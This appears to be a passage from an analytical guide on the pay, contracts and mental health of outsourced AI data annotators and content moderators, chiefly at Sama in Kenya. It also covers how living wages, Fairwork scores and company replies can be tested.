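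The drop can be even larger, because Anker studies usually estimate other spending as a percentage of food spending, which is 70% in the example. Applying that 70% to the adults' food alone would cut other spending to 5,600 shillings and the living wage to 14,750, barely half the original figure. Fairwork doesn't say how Sama handled this step.

The Anker method bases its estimate on a typical family so that workers can afford to have one. A salary doesn't go up when someone has a baby, and many young workers support parents or younger siblings. Sama could reasonably have replied that many of its workers were young and had no children. A company can fairly estimate what a single adult needs, as long as it labels the estimate that way.

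In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama its point for paying a living wage because the company had committed to using the Anker method. In 2025 it withheld the point because Sama's salaries were below independent living-wage estimates that included dependants. The change looks right, since Sama's latest increase had raised its minimum salary in Kenya by only 685 shillings, or 2.3%. Michael, the annotator who had found his time on the bench stressful, told Fairwork that his recent pay rise hadn't kept up with living costs and he had to borrow money.

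The Global Living Wage Coalition currently lists a living wage of 40,655 shillings for Lake Naivasha, which represents Kenyan towns outside the big cities, and 34,604 for rural Kericho. Sama's lowest salary was 24% below the Naivasha figure and 11% below the Kericho figure. Neither estimate is for Nairobi, where housing generally costs more, so the shortfall there was probably larger. The Naivasha figure comes from a March 2014 study, which the coalition has updated with Kenya's consumer price index. If local rents rose faster than prices in general, the updated figure would be too low.

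### The Living Tariff and the gap between women and men

In WageIndicator's 2026 survey of 57 data workers, 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, after adjusting for hours. But only two in ten men and no women reached WageIndicator's Living Tariff.

The Living Tariff is for self-employed people. It starts from what a person needs to live on and adds costs that an employer would otherwise cover, such as insurance, internet access and electricity, so it is higher than a living wage for an employee. It suits a freelancer who labels images at home, but is too demanding a test for an annotator whose employer provides the desk, computer and power. Since the sample includes workers from outsourcing firms, some of the women who earned less than the Living Tariff may still have earned a living wage. The result is most worrying for freelancers, who pay these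 costs themselves and whom Kenya's minimum wage doesn't protect.

Women in the survey earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or firm in the previous month, 16% less than the men's average of 26,107. WageIndicator did not adjust these averages for hours. Hourly pay would be the same if, for example, the men worked 195 hours and the women 163. Men's longer hours probably explain at least part of the gap, because more women than men reached the hours-adjusted minimum, and some men reported 229 paid hours in the month. Wilson and colleagues also found that women earned less, worked shorter hours and had less experience.

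This doesn't rule out unequal pay. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, says women doing very high-quality work can find that a male counterpart earned far more. Shorter paid hours may themselves reflect unfair treatment if managers give men more of the work, or if women have less time because they look after children. Women in the survey also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The best test would compare hourly pay and the number of hours offered for women and men with similar experience on the same project.

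### One salary, six comparisons

All six comparisons in the table use Sama's lowest salary. The legal minimums include 15% for housing, and the hourly figures are based on a 45-hour contract.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Salary of 30,805 shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | None | About $238 before tax |
| Pay per hour worked | None | 158 shillings, or 142 with five unpaid hours a week |
| Legal minimum, May 2026 | Labourer in Nairobi: 20,755 | 48% above |
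| | General clerk in Nairobi: 31,966 | 4% below |
| Living wage | Lake Naivasha: 40,655 | 24% below |
| Local average | 69,800 to 76,200 | 56% to 60% below |
| Similar jobs | Security guard: 30,000 | 3% above |

A full 20% bonus would raise the salary to 36,966 shillings, still below the living wage. Living wage comparisons normally leave out such bonuses and overtime pay because workers can't count on them.

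The local average is the weakest of these benchmarks. Wilson and colleagues put Kenya's average monthly earnings at $540, and Pidoux and colleagues at $590. A small number of high salaries can pull an average far above what most people earn, and earnings statistics usually cover formal jobs much better than the informal work that most Kenyans do. A data worker who earns less than half the average could therefore earn more than many of their neighbours. The median, which half of earners exceed, would be more useful.

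The security guard's 30,000 shillings is a separate minimum wage for private security firms. Amadala and Lawi report that a court dismissed a challenge to it in February 2025, but that the guards' union says several firms ignore it. The guard they interviewed works 12 hours a night, so an annotator on similar pay would earn more per hour. Call centre staff at the same outsourcing firm would be a closer comparison for annotators, because they have similar schooling and often the same kind of contract.

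### Whether the jobs pay more than the alternatives

Defenders of outsourcing argue that these jobs pay better than anything else the workers could get. The randomised trial in Nairobi supports this claim, since training and a referral to Sama raised monthly earnings by 37%. Wilson and colleagues accept that data work provides income where formal jobs are scarce, but argue that this scarcity lets employers exploit people. Faith, the image annotator whose contract Sama renewed every six months, told Fairwork that when workers raised problems, managers reminded them how many others wanted the job.

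A fair comparison has to cover a whole year. An annotator who earns 30,805 shillings a month but spends one month in four without work or pay averages about 23,100 a month. That is slightly less than the current minimum for a junior clerk, even before the clerk's housing allowance. The annotator might prefer the clerk's job if it were steady, especially if the annotation work involved unpaid overtime.

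To test the argument properly, researchers would need to know what data workers earned before and after the job, and what similar rejected applicants earned. They would have to count months without pay and compare people with the same education. Most of WageIndicator's respondents had a bachelor's degree, so a labourer's wage is a poor measure of what they could earn elsewhere. An average graduate salary could also mislead, because many graduates can't find a graduate job. The earnings of rejected applicants would probably be the best guide.

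The argument is probably right for many people who would otherwise have no formal job. But an employer that pays more than the alternatives may still be able to afford a living wage. Raising Sama's lowest salary to the Naivasha estimate would have cost 9,850 shillings a month per worker, or about 39 US cents per contracted hour before any extra payroll contributions. OpenAI's 2021 price of $12.50 an hour would have had to rise by about 3% to cover this. Other clients may have paid much less, in which case the same 39 cents would have been a larger percentage increase.

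### What AI companies require of suppliers

Few AI companies publish a specific pay requirement for their suppliers. Meta said in December 2024 that moderators at its contractors earned more than the industry standard in their markets. A firm can meet that standard and still pay badly if the whole industry pays badly. Kinyua says that Meta's direct employees tend to earn good money, while pay for outsourced work is extremely low.

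Anthropic has said in documents about its Claude models that it seeks partners who believe in fair and ethical compensation, but this gives workers no figure to check their pay against. Google DeepMind went further in 2022, when it worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, on guidelines that call for pay above the local living wage. That is a better standard, but the dispute at Sama shows that compliance depends heavily on who calculates the living wage, since a supplier could leave out the cost of children's food and still report that it complies.

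Clients also have a legal reason to avoid setting pay, because a client that dictates wages is easier to portray as the workers' real employer. Google required its suppliers in the United States to pay at least $15 an hour until 2024, when it dropped the rule while American regulators were trying to make it easier to treat clients as joint employers. This legal risk discourages the companies with the most money from taking responsibility for pay. Lawmakers could fix this by making clients liable for unpaid wages whether or not they set the rate.

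Fairwork now offers certification to companies that write its standards into their supplier agreements. A useful pay clause would name an independent living wage estimate for the city where people work, require the supplier to pay at least that much for normal hours, excluding bonuses, and raise the client's price whenever the estimate rises. The client should also ask for anonymised payroll records that show hours worked and any months without work.

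## Assessing psychological strain and its causes

Psychological harm in data work can come from violent videos, from high demands with little control, or from insecurity about job and income. Reports often treat the harm as a single problem and blame the videos, but an investigator has to tell the causes apart because they need different remedies. Blurring images, for example, doesn't help a worker whose contract is about to end. Better pay would remove some worries, but well-paid workers can become ill too. In the American part of *I've Seen Enough*, 58% of the content moderators earned the equivalent of $90,000 a year or more, and 8 of the 19 scored above the usual cut-off for depression.

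### How disturbing material, job strain and insecurity do harm

People can learn fear by watching others suffer, even when they are safe themselves. The brain links the scene to cues such as a sound or a place. Similar cues can later bring back unwanted images, a racing heart and an urge to avoid reminders. If such symptoms persist, they can amount to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, videos and pictures can cause PTSD in someone who has to view them repeatedly for work. Most people who go through a potentially traumatic event don't develop the disorder; *I've Seen Enough* cites an estimate that 4% do.

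Symptoms of this kind often indicate their cause. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that four former Facebook moderators in Kenya developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing decomposing bodies at work. Low pay is unlikely to explain that fear.

In the model that the sociologist Robert Karasek set out in 1979, job strain comes from high demands combined with low control. Demands include the amount and speed of work, and control means the freedom to decide how and when to do it. A surgeon's work is demanding, but the surgeon can slow down for a difficult step. Odongo reports that moderators at Sama first had 70 seconds per item and later 50, and that the company monitored their activity to the minute. Someone who can't slow down or take a break has little chance to recover during the day. Over months, this can lead to exhaustion, poor sleep and depression,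 regardless of the content a moderator sees.

Job insecurity harms workers even while they are employed, because they worry about losing their jobs. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, kept his work during the 2026 layoffs but told WageIndicator he didn't know whether he would still have a job in a month or two. Job insecurity can also add to job strain, because people who fear losing their income take on more work. Mwaura said some workers had back pain from sitting for 16 or 18 hours.

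An annotator who never sees a violent image can therefore still become ill. *I've Seen Enough* compared the 19 American moderators with 26 people in data labelling or technical support who did not expect to see distressing content. Eight of these 26 also scored above the cut-off for depression, and half had at least moderate physical symptoms such as headaches or stomach trouble. Ten drank at a hazardous level, compared with two of the moderators. Some of the 26 may have had these problems before they took the job.

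### What workers say in surveys

In Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 54 of 63 people named high emotional stress as a problem at work and 47 named a lack of psychological support. At the two main employers, 83% of Sama workers and 73% of Majorel workers reported high emotional stress. The Majorel figure represents 8 of 11 people, so one more person reporting it would have raised the figure to 82%.

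Respondents ticked these problems on a list, which doesn't show how severe the stress was, how long it lasted or what caused it. Nearly all of them had moderated content, so there was no group of annotators for comparison. Many also reported the other possible causes, with 56 ticking low pay and 40 unclear expectations. The survey is good evidence that the work was stressful for these people, but it can't show how much of the stress came from the videos.

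Six in ten of the 57 workers in WageIndicator's survey called their work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten were worried about their future. Exhaustion was more common among people with intense job insecurity. Insecurity may cause exhaustion, but exhaustion may also make people feel less able to keep a job. Everyone aged 30 or over was worried, but this was probably a small group, since the average age was 27. Worrying about the future was also a sensible reaction to mass layoffs, not a symptom of illness.

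### From a single question to a diagnosis

A validated scale asks about several symptoms over a fixed period, and researchers have checked its scores against other measures, ideally clinical interviews. The ones most relevant to data work are:

| Measure | What it covers | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression | 10 out of 27 |
| PDS-5 | Traumatic events and symptoms of PTSD | 27.5 out of 80 |
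| CORE-10 | General psychological distress in the past week | 25 out of 40 for severe distress |
| Job Content Questionnaire | Demands and control at work | No agreed figure |
| Clinical interview | Symptoms, history and other explanations | Formal diagnostic criteria |

A score above a threshold is not a diagnosis, and screening can greatly overstate a rare illness. If *p* is the true share of people who are ill, *s* the share of ill people the scale catches and *f* the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, then

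share above the threshold = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a screening scale correctly flags 85% of people with depression and wrongly flags 15% of people without it. If 10% of a workforce is depressed, the scale will flag 22% of workers (8.5% correctly and 13.5% wrongly), more than twice the true share.

The error shrinks as the illness becomes more common. *I've Seen Enough* also surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America, and 48.5% of them scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. With the same error rates, the true share would be about 48%. *Assessing the psychological wellbeing and resilience of frontline health workers in Uganda* found that 17.5% of 1,800 health workers reached the same threshold. The moderators' rate is worryingly high even compared with the rate in this other stressful occupation. The PTSD rates were closer, at 26% for the moderators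 and 30% for the Ugandan health workers, though the two studies may have measured PTSD differently.

A questionnaire's error rate can change with language and culture. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) covers 12 measures and lists the countries and languages in which researchers have validated them. An investigator in Nairobi should check this list before giving an English questionnaire to moderators hired because they speak Amharic or Somali.

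Researchers using job strain scales often count people as strained if their demands are above the sample's median and their control is below it. This method can count at most half of a workforce as strained, even if everyone in it has high demands and little control. It is better to compare the scores with those of another workforce, such as call centre staff.

Clinical interviews take much longer than questionnaires but can change the result considerably. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one of them with PTSD. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, but the symptoms were still mild, averaging about 5 points out of 80. The comparison group averaged almost zero, partly because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying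 trauma.

The difference in mood disorders matters more. Moderators were 8.2 times as likely to have a current mood disorder, which corresponds to about six of the 19 moderators and one of the 26 other workers. With those counts, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 1 to 63. The study makes it likely that moderators have more mood disorders than similar workers, but it is far too small to show how many more.

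### The diagnoses in the Kenyan litigation

The most serious findings come from the moderators' lawsuit against Meta and Sama, which is still open. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for an assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81% of those assessed as having severe PTSD. Odongo adds that the diagnoses included generalised anxiety disorder and major depression, and that at least 40 moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

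The moderators who were assessed were not a random sample. They had joined a lawsuit, agreed to an examination and were each seeking 50 million shillings, about $386,000, for mental distress. Some may have exaggerated, and people without symptoms had less reason to volunteer. But selection alone can't explain the result. If none of the 41 claimants who weren't assessed had severe PTSD, the share among all 185 would still be 63%. If all the claimants were among the 260 moderators Sama made redundant in 2023, and none of the others had severe PTSD, the share among the 260 would be 45%.

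The accuracy of the diagnoses therefore matters more than who volunteered. A senior psychiatrist's examination is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer, but the press accounts don't report which interview or scale Kanyanya used, or whether a second doctor confirmed the results. The court could settle much of this by having an independent psychiatrist re-examine 30 randomly chosen claimants.

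Kanyanya concluded that Facebook moderation was the main cause of the moderators' symptoms. He examined them about a year after they stopped moderating, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, so their symptoms had lasted a long time. By then they had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants who had depended on work permits. Those troubles could well have caused or deepened depression and anxiety, but they are a much less convincing explanation for flashbacks and nightmares about particular posts.

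The Kenyan and American moderators were in very different situations, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. The Kenyan claimants told Kanyanya that they reviewed graphic content for eight to ten hours a day, while the Americans averaged 4.7 hours of potentially distressing material. The Americans also still had their jobs, and most earned good salaries. Neither group's results should be taken to represent moderators in general.

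Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British organisation supporting the claimants, told CNN that the work had traumatised "100 percent" of those tested, whereas the 81% refers only to severe PTSD. Odongo's article also covers a newer claim by 30 workers but cites the same mass diagnoses, so these should be counted only once.

### What recent studies show about the causes

The sample with the best coverage, in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), included 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. The moderators' average CORE-10 score was about half that of the African moderators surveyed in 2026, but more than twice the 4.7 found in an earlier general population sample.

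Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3) than those who saw it less than monthly. The difference is fairly large, about two thirds of a standard deviation. But Spence and DeMarco asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing. A person who is already depressed may find more posts distressing, which would exaggerate the effect of exposure.

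In *I've Seen Enough*, by contrast, the hours that the 166 international moderators spent on distressing content did not predict their symptoms. One likely reason is that the analysis also adjusted for intrusive memories and the distress they caused. If violent videos cause PTSD partly by causing such memories, this adjustment removes some of the effect that the analysis was meant to measure.

Negative thoughts about oneself and the future were the strongest predictor, but they are close to being a symptom of depression, so this result does little to explain what causes it. A poorer workplace culture was associated with slightly more depression, but not with more PTSD. The study concludes that its findings strongly implicate organisational context. This may well be right, but a modest correlation at one point in time is weak evidence for it.

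In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support said that moving to moderation had improved their wellbeing. The company had designed a counselling service specifically for moderators, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, dealing with customers all day can apparently be worse for some people than reviewing posts.

Neither study lists job strain or the time left on a contract among its measures. Research in other occupations has repeatedly linked insecure jobs to poorer mental health, but the direct evidence for data workers is little more than WageIndicator's correlation. Insecurity may harm these workers as much as the videos do, and researchers have studied it far less.

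### How to separate the causes

The simplest approach is to compare annotators and moderators at the same firm who have similar pay, hours and targets, and to divide each group by how long their contracts have left. These are invented average scores on the CORE-10:

| Group | One year left on contract | One month left on contract |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 8 | 12 |
| Moderators | 13 | 20 |

Here moderation adds five points for people with a year left on their contracts, and having only a month left adds four for annotators. Moderators with a month left score 12 points above annotators with a year left, three more than the sum of the two effects. That would suggest that each problem makes the other worse, perhaps because people on short contracts don't dare ask for a break from violent material.

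If scores vary as much as they did in Spence and DeMarco's sample, about 50 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a four-point difference. Detecting the extra three points would take about 180 in each group, or more than 700 altogether, so a firm or a client would probably have to cooperate.

The comparison could still mislead, because it would miss moderators who had quit over the material, and a firm may give its longest contracts to people who already cope well. Following the same workers over time avoids much of this problem. Researchers could measure distress two months before a contract ends, in its last week and a month after the renewal decision. If scores rise towards the end date and fall after renewal while the work stays the same, insecurity is the likely cause.

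Researchers can use other changes at work as similar tests. If a moderator moves from violent videos to spam and the target stays the same, any improvement probably comes from the change in material. When a firm cuts the time per item from 70 seconds to 50, researchers can compare teams that have switched with teams that haven't yet.

### Whether counselling, breaks and exposure limits work

Spence and DeMarco found no significant difference in general distress between moderators who used the company's wellbeing services and those who didn't, but users had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering). The lack of a significant difference in distress is weak evidence against counselling, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek it, which could hide a real benefit. Users also valued the services for other reasons, and 61% of all respondents said the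 services made them feel valued or heard.

Worries about confidentiality were more clearly linked to distress. Almost a third of the moderators were at least somewhat concerned that the service was not confidential, and they scored worse on every measure. Employers could reduce this worry by paying an outside provider that reports nothing about individuals to managers.

Contract workers also have trouble getting mental health care. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a moderator without adequate insurance who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Others avoided counselling because they feared traumatising the counsellor. Odongo reports that moderators in Kenya had medical cover of about 50,000 shillings each (roughly $390), and that many thought their NDAs prevented them from telling a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

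Companies also offer training meant to prevent harm. The outsourcing firm TaskUs runs sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system, and its own researchers evaluated them. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 new moderators, of whom 131 had data at the last of three time points. In this smaller group, secondary trauma barely changed, while burnout rose slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations.

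Savio and colleagues see the stable trauma scores as a sign that the programme protects people, but without a control group, nobody can tell whether the scores would have stayed the same anyway. The 180 people missing at the end had started with somewhat higher burnout, averaging about 18.0 compared with 16.9 for those who remained. The paper describes a follow-up of 18 months, but the average time between a person's first and last survey was about 11 months.

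The researchers argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the programme for a trial. This would be a good argument if they already knew that the programme worked. TaskUs could also have introduced it to teams in random order, so that everyone eventually took part, or compared it with the same amount of paid time off.

Meta says its moderators can blur images or view them in black and white. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues tested whether these formats reduce distress in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), which reports two experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 people to judge normal, blurred or greyscale versions of 32 images, most of them disturbing. Anxiety, low mood and the number of intrusive memories increased by similar amounts in all three groups. In the second, 365 people chose their own format.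 Seventy percent preferred normal images, and their mood and anxiety changed about as much as those of people who chose blurred or greyscale ones.

Few of the participants were moderators, and a half-hour online session is very different from a year in the job. An earlier trial with working moderators had more mixed results. Two weeks of greyscale images improved positive mood in 76 people, two weeks of blurred images reduced it in 37, and neither affected negative mood. Offering these tools to moderators who like them makes sense, but Meta shouldn't present them as protection against trauma.

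The evidence on breaks is even thinner. In one experiment that Savio and colleagues describe, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during their breaks, and the experienced moderators reported more stress. This supports letting people choose how to spend their breaks, but it doesn't justify shortening them. Rest from a fast, closely monitored task is still worthwhile, provided the employer lowers the day's target to allow for it.

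Limits on exposure have better indirect support. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing content daily were clearly more distressed, while those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who rarely saw it. Days without graphic material may therefore help more than cutting an hour of exposure from every day. No trial appears to have tested this, but a firm could easily do so by rotating moderators between queues on a random schedule and measuring their distress every month.

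None of these measures replaces treatment for someone who already has PTSD. There is good evidence that therapy focused on the traumatic memories helps other patients, but it usually takes a few months of regular sessions. A moderator whose health cover ends with a three-month contract could lose access to the therapist partway through, so employers should pay for the full treatment even if the job ends first.

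## Testing the company's reply and checking whether conditions changed

An investigator who has dated records of contracts, hours and pay should show the findings to the employer and the client before publishing them. Either may have documents that prove a finding wrong, and a written reply gives later investigators something to check.

### Putting findings to the employer and the client

Writing to the outsourcing firm and its client at the same time, in separate letters, works best because each may say the other is responsible. The outsourcing firm can answer questions about rosters, renewals and pay, and the client can answer questions about price, notice and what it checks. Each finding should give the practice, the site and the months, but no detail that only one worker could have supplied, since even a cancelled day off can identify someone on a team of eight.

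Companies tend to answer broad questions in general terms. A firm asked whether it treats workers fairly can send its code of conduct, but if it is asked how many annotators in Nairobi had contracts of three months or less on 1 March, it has to give a number or visibly decline to.

Companies also need time to answer. Equidem lists a reply from Scale AI dated 24 April 2025, one from Meta dated 29 April and two from OpenAI in May. It launched its report on 28 May, so Scale AI had at least a month's notice.

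A company's reply can sound complete without addressing the finding. Meta told Equidem that it requires its contractors to provide "24/7 on-site support with trained practitioners", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Even with this requirement, a moderator may still have waited weeks for an appointment. The table pairs four real replies with records that could be used to test them.

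| Company's reply | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Meta requires contractors to provide support day and night | Counsellors' rosters, waiting times and the number of requests for a session that they met |
| OpenAI investigated the workers' claims and found no evidence | The suppliers and months it covered, the payroll records it read and the number of workers it interviewed without a manager present |
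| Sama's senior managers did not know how common one-month contracts had become | Monthly counts of contracts by length, and the names of the managers who received them |
| Appen says the living-wage figure that Fairwork used is for a family, not one worker | The family size and number of earners behind the figure |

Fairwork assessed Appen's site in Imus, in the Philippines, in 2024 and 2025, and judged its pay against an estimate by the IBON Foundation. Appen argued that the estimate covers a whole family. IBON advised Fairwork to keep applying it to each worker, because nobody can know how many earners each family has. But the Anker method, which Fairwork applied to Sama, handles this by using the typical number of earners. Appen's objection was therefore reasonable. Even so, 57% of the 129 workers who answered Fairwork's survey worried about covering their living costs most of the time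 or always. When a company disputes a benchmark on sensible grounds, an investigator can publish the result under both versions of the benchmark.

### Telling a policy from a practice

For each policy a company sends, an investigator should find out when it took effect, whether the workers it covers know about it, and what would look different in the company's records if managers followed it.

Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise, required its partner organisations to give every worker a form with the terms of each project. Alyanak and colleagues found that nobody checked whether they did, so some workers may not have received one. Some had also never heard of the advisory board that was supposed to represent them.

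Moderators at Appen had a tool that blurred images, but management acknowledged that moderators had "no choice but to unblur the image" when blurring prevented an accurate decision. Usage logs would show how often this happened.

Dates matter because companies can get credit for the same reform twice. In 2023 Cant and colleagues listed an update to Sama's overtime policy that allowed time off in place of pay. In 2025 Fairwork listed the same provision among that year's changes, describing it as a commitment from 2023. Both lists also include a change to the whistleblowing policy so that it mentions maternity leave, though the 2025 entry may have been a further revision. Readers could see what had changed if they had a dated copy of each version of the policies.

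Visits are also limited as evidence, because managers may behave differently while researchers are present. When Fairwork's researchers were watching the production floor at Sama in 2023, a worker told them that managers usually shouted but weren't doing so because the researchers were there. The researchers' presence doesn't affect payroll and login records from the weeks before a visit.

Repeating a survey can show whether workers notice a change, but small differences may be due to chance. If Fairwork surveyed another 129 people at Appen, the share who worried about living costs most of the time or always would have to fall from 57% to about 45% before chance became an unlikely explanation, even if both samples were random.

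### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork rates companies on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. For pay, the first point requires at least the legal minimum for all hours worked, and the second requires a living wage.

Most points also require a company to meet every item on a list. The list for secure employment has five items, including the option of a permanent contract after three years and the right to bring a representative to end-of-contract meetings. A company that meets four of the five scores zero, the same as a company that meets none.

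The researchers gather three kinds of evidence: public documents, material from managers, and interviews with workers, sometimes along with a survey. They assign preliminary scores and send an anonymised summary to external reviewers, who score it independently. Everyone then meets to agree on a provisional score. The company can respond with more evidence, or change its policies, before the score becomes final.

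Both external reviewers of Sama's 2025 assessment also appear in Fairwork's list of its own team, so they are not fully external. They can catch a colleague's poor judgement, but they probably share Fairwork's general outlook, and they can't tell from a summary that someone misread an interview.

If the evidence is insufficient, Fairwork withholds the point but stresses that this doesn't mean the company violates the standard, so nobody should quote a low score as a finding of abuse. The rule is sensible because it gives companies a reason to cooperate and avoids accusing them without proof.

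| Principle | Sama 2023 | Sama 2025 | Humans in the Loop 2025 | Appen 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

### Why Sama's score fell

Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in early 2023. Fairwork's first findings, which it shared with the company that August, supported no points. Sama then sent more evidence and made or promised 24 changes, which brought its score to five points by December. In 2025 it scored three. Fairwork could not confirm seven of the original 24 changes. It also recorded 22 further changes, at least four of which were still promises.

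The fall in Sama's Fairwork score from five to three is poor evidence that conditions got worse. Sama lost the point for a living wage and the point for paid leave and a safety net. It lost the living-wage point because Fairwork required stricter proof. Fairwork gave that point for a commitment in 2023, but withheld it in 2025 after checking Sama's calculation.

The other lost point is harder to interpret. Fairwork withheld it in 2025 because workers on casual contracts had no paid leave or private health insurance. Sama may have started using more casual contracts, which would be a real decline in conditions, or Fairwork may have overlooked them in 2023. Counts of casual staff for both years would show which explanation is right.

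Sama's refusal to allow site visits and a company-wide survey in 2025 probably explains little of the fall in its score. Both lost points depended on pay figures and policies that Sama could document without either. Access might have helped it gain points elsewhere, but Appen allowed a visit and a survey and still received no points for conditions or contracts.

Fairwork also applied its stricter standard unevenly. In 2025 it refused Sama the first management point because new safeguards for people who complain had not yet changed what happened in practice, but it gave Sama the minimum-wage point after the company rewrote its overtime policy. If it had treated both promises the same way, Sama would have scored two points.

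A fairer comparison would use Sama's scores from before it responded. In 2023 that score was zero. Fairwork hasn't published the equivalent for 2025, but the points for minimum wage and safe conditions both relied partly on changes Sama made during the assessment, so the 2025 score may have been as low as one. On that measure Sama improved slightly, which fits Fairwork's view that some conditions were better than in 2023.

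### Humans in the Loop and the problem of subcontracting

Humans in the Loop averaged about 125 active workers per quarter, most of them in Syria. It hired some directly in Bulgaria and reached others through partner organisations. Four partners, in Syria, Afghanistan, Kenya and Lebanon, were active at the end of the research. Alyanak and colleagues received only 19 survey responses, held six interviews and could not recruit workers from every partner. Meetings with the Lebanese partner stalled, probably because of the conflict there.

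The researchers asked Humans in the Loop to show how it knew what its partners were doing. In 2024 it didn't know enough. Some subcontracted workers could not contact the company directly, and it learned how much was being deducted from their pay only through its own audit.

That audit is the most useful of the company's 14 changes. Every quarter, the company asks at least 10% of workers how much money they received, which checks what reached them rather than what the company sent. If it contacts 13 of its 125 workers at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a problem that affects 20% of the workforce. The chance falls to about 50% for a problem that affects 5%, and the company is small enough that it could ask everyone instead.

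Humans in the Loop scored twice as many points as Sama, but its freelancers have no paid leave or secure employment, while Sama gave its fixed-term staff leave and health insurance. Humans in the Loop's two management points also depended partly on new commitments, such as restarting its complaints system. Its higher total therefore doesn't make it the better employer, and someone choosing between the two jobs would learn more from the separate scores than from the totals.

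### Voluntary scoring and certification

Nobody can force a company to accept a Fairwork score or act on it, so the pressure to do so comes from clients, investors and journalists who read the result. That pressure clearly persuaded Sama, Appen and Humans in the Loop to rewrite documents, and some of the rewritten clauses are valuable to workers. There is much less evidence that it changed conditions on the production floor. Fairwork reports more than 350 positive changes to company practices in 40 countries in its certification material, but a new paragraph in a policy and a pay rise would each count as one change.

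The certification scheme for clients at the top of the supply chain has four phases. The client maps its suppliers and identifies the risks, agrees on a plan, carries it out with training for suppliers, and undergoes a follow-up audit one or two years later. Companies can also choose only an audit, which covers the first two phases. A certified client gets the label "Fairwork Onboard" in the first phase and "Fairwork Endorsed" once a follow-up audit confirms lasting improvement. "Onboard" therefore shows that a company has started the process, but readers could easily mistake it for a sign of good conditions.

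Other certificates measure different things. In 2025, the year its Fairwork score fell, Sama renewed its B Corp certification, which covers a company's overall social and environmental performance. Business Today's *Tech firm Sama earns higher B Corp certification* presents this as an improvement. The announcement in National Law Review, *Sama Achieves B Corp Recertification and Releases 2024 Impact Report*, mentions renewable electricity, mentoring and grants to social enterprises. These may all be worthwhile, but they don't show whether an annotator will get another contract.

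### Terms in the client's purchasing contract

A supplier that improves conditions on its own risks losing orders, because clients can easily move them elsewhere. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, conclude from their fieldwork at Sama that lasting improvement needs pressure from clients, organised workers or the law. This is persuasive on pay and contract length. It excuses the company less for the bullying and sexual harassment that workers reported, because the prices clients paid did not make either necessary.

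In 2021 the Partnership on AI recommended that AI companies choose suppliers ethically, set appropriate prices and payment terms, and communicate directly with workers. These recommendations bind nobody until a client puts them in a contract. To protect workers, the contract would need at least:

- a minimum period of notice, and payment for a minimum amount of work
- access for independent researchers to sites, payroll records and the full staff list
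- a share of the price that the client holds back until it has checked that workers received their wages
- time and money to fix a violation before the client can leave because of it
- a right for workers to enforce the terms on their hours and pay

The last term matters because normally only the client and the supplier can sue over their contract, and a client has little reason to go to court over the supplier's work schedules. Some legal systems let a contract give rights to outsiders, but the contract usually has to make this clear.

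Humans in the Loop applies such terms to its own partners. It now collects the signed project forms from them and pays each partner only after it has resolved any discrepancies or complaints. All the partners active at the time signed the new agreement. Withholding payment is far more persuasive than a code of conduct, though it could hurt workers if a small partner can't pay them until it gets paid. Alyanak and colleagues report only the first audit, which took place before the new terms, so there is no published evidence yet that deductions fell.

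### Unions and workers' associations

A recognised union can negotiate a binding agreement with the employer and act when the employer breaks it. It also hears about problems throughout the year, whereas an auditor visits once. No outsourcing firm in the Fairwork assessments had such an agreement with a union. Muldoon and colleagues note that more than 150 workers in Nairobi agreed to form a union in 2023. Two years later, Sama had a written policy on freedom of association but had not recognised any independent workers' body. One worker told Fairwork that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice".

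Forums that the company sets up are easier to get but weaker. They can fix practical problems, but they can't call a strike or take the company to court. Appen created an Engagement Forum where workers can discuss company policies, which helped the company earn a point for representation. At Humans in the Loop, a staff member assessed applications to the advisory board, though the company promised to hold elections when the members' terms ended in early 2026.

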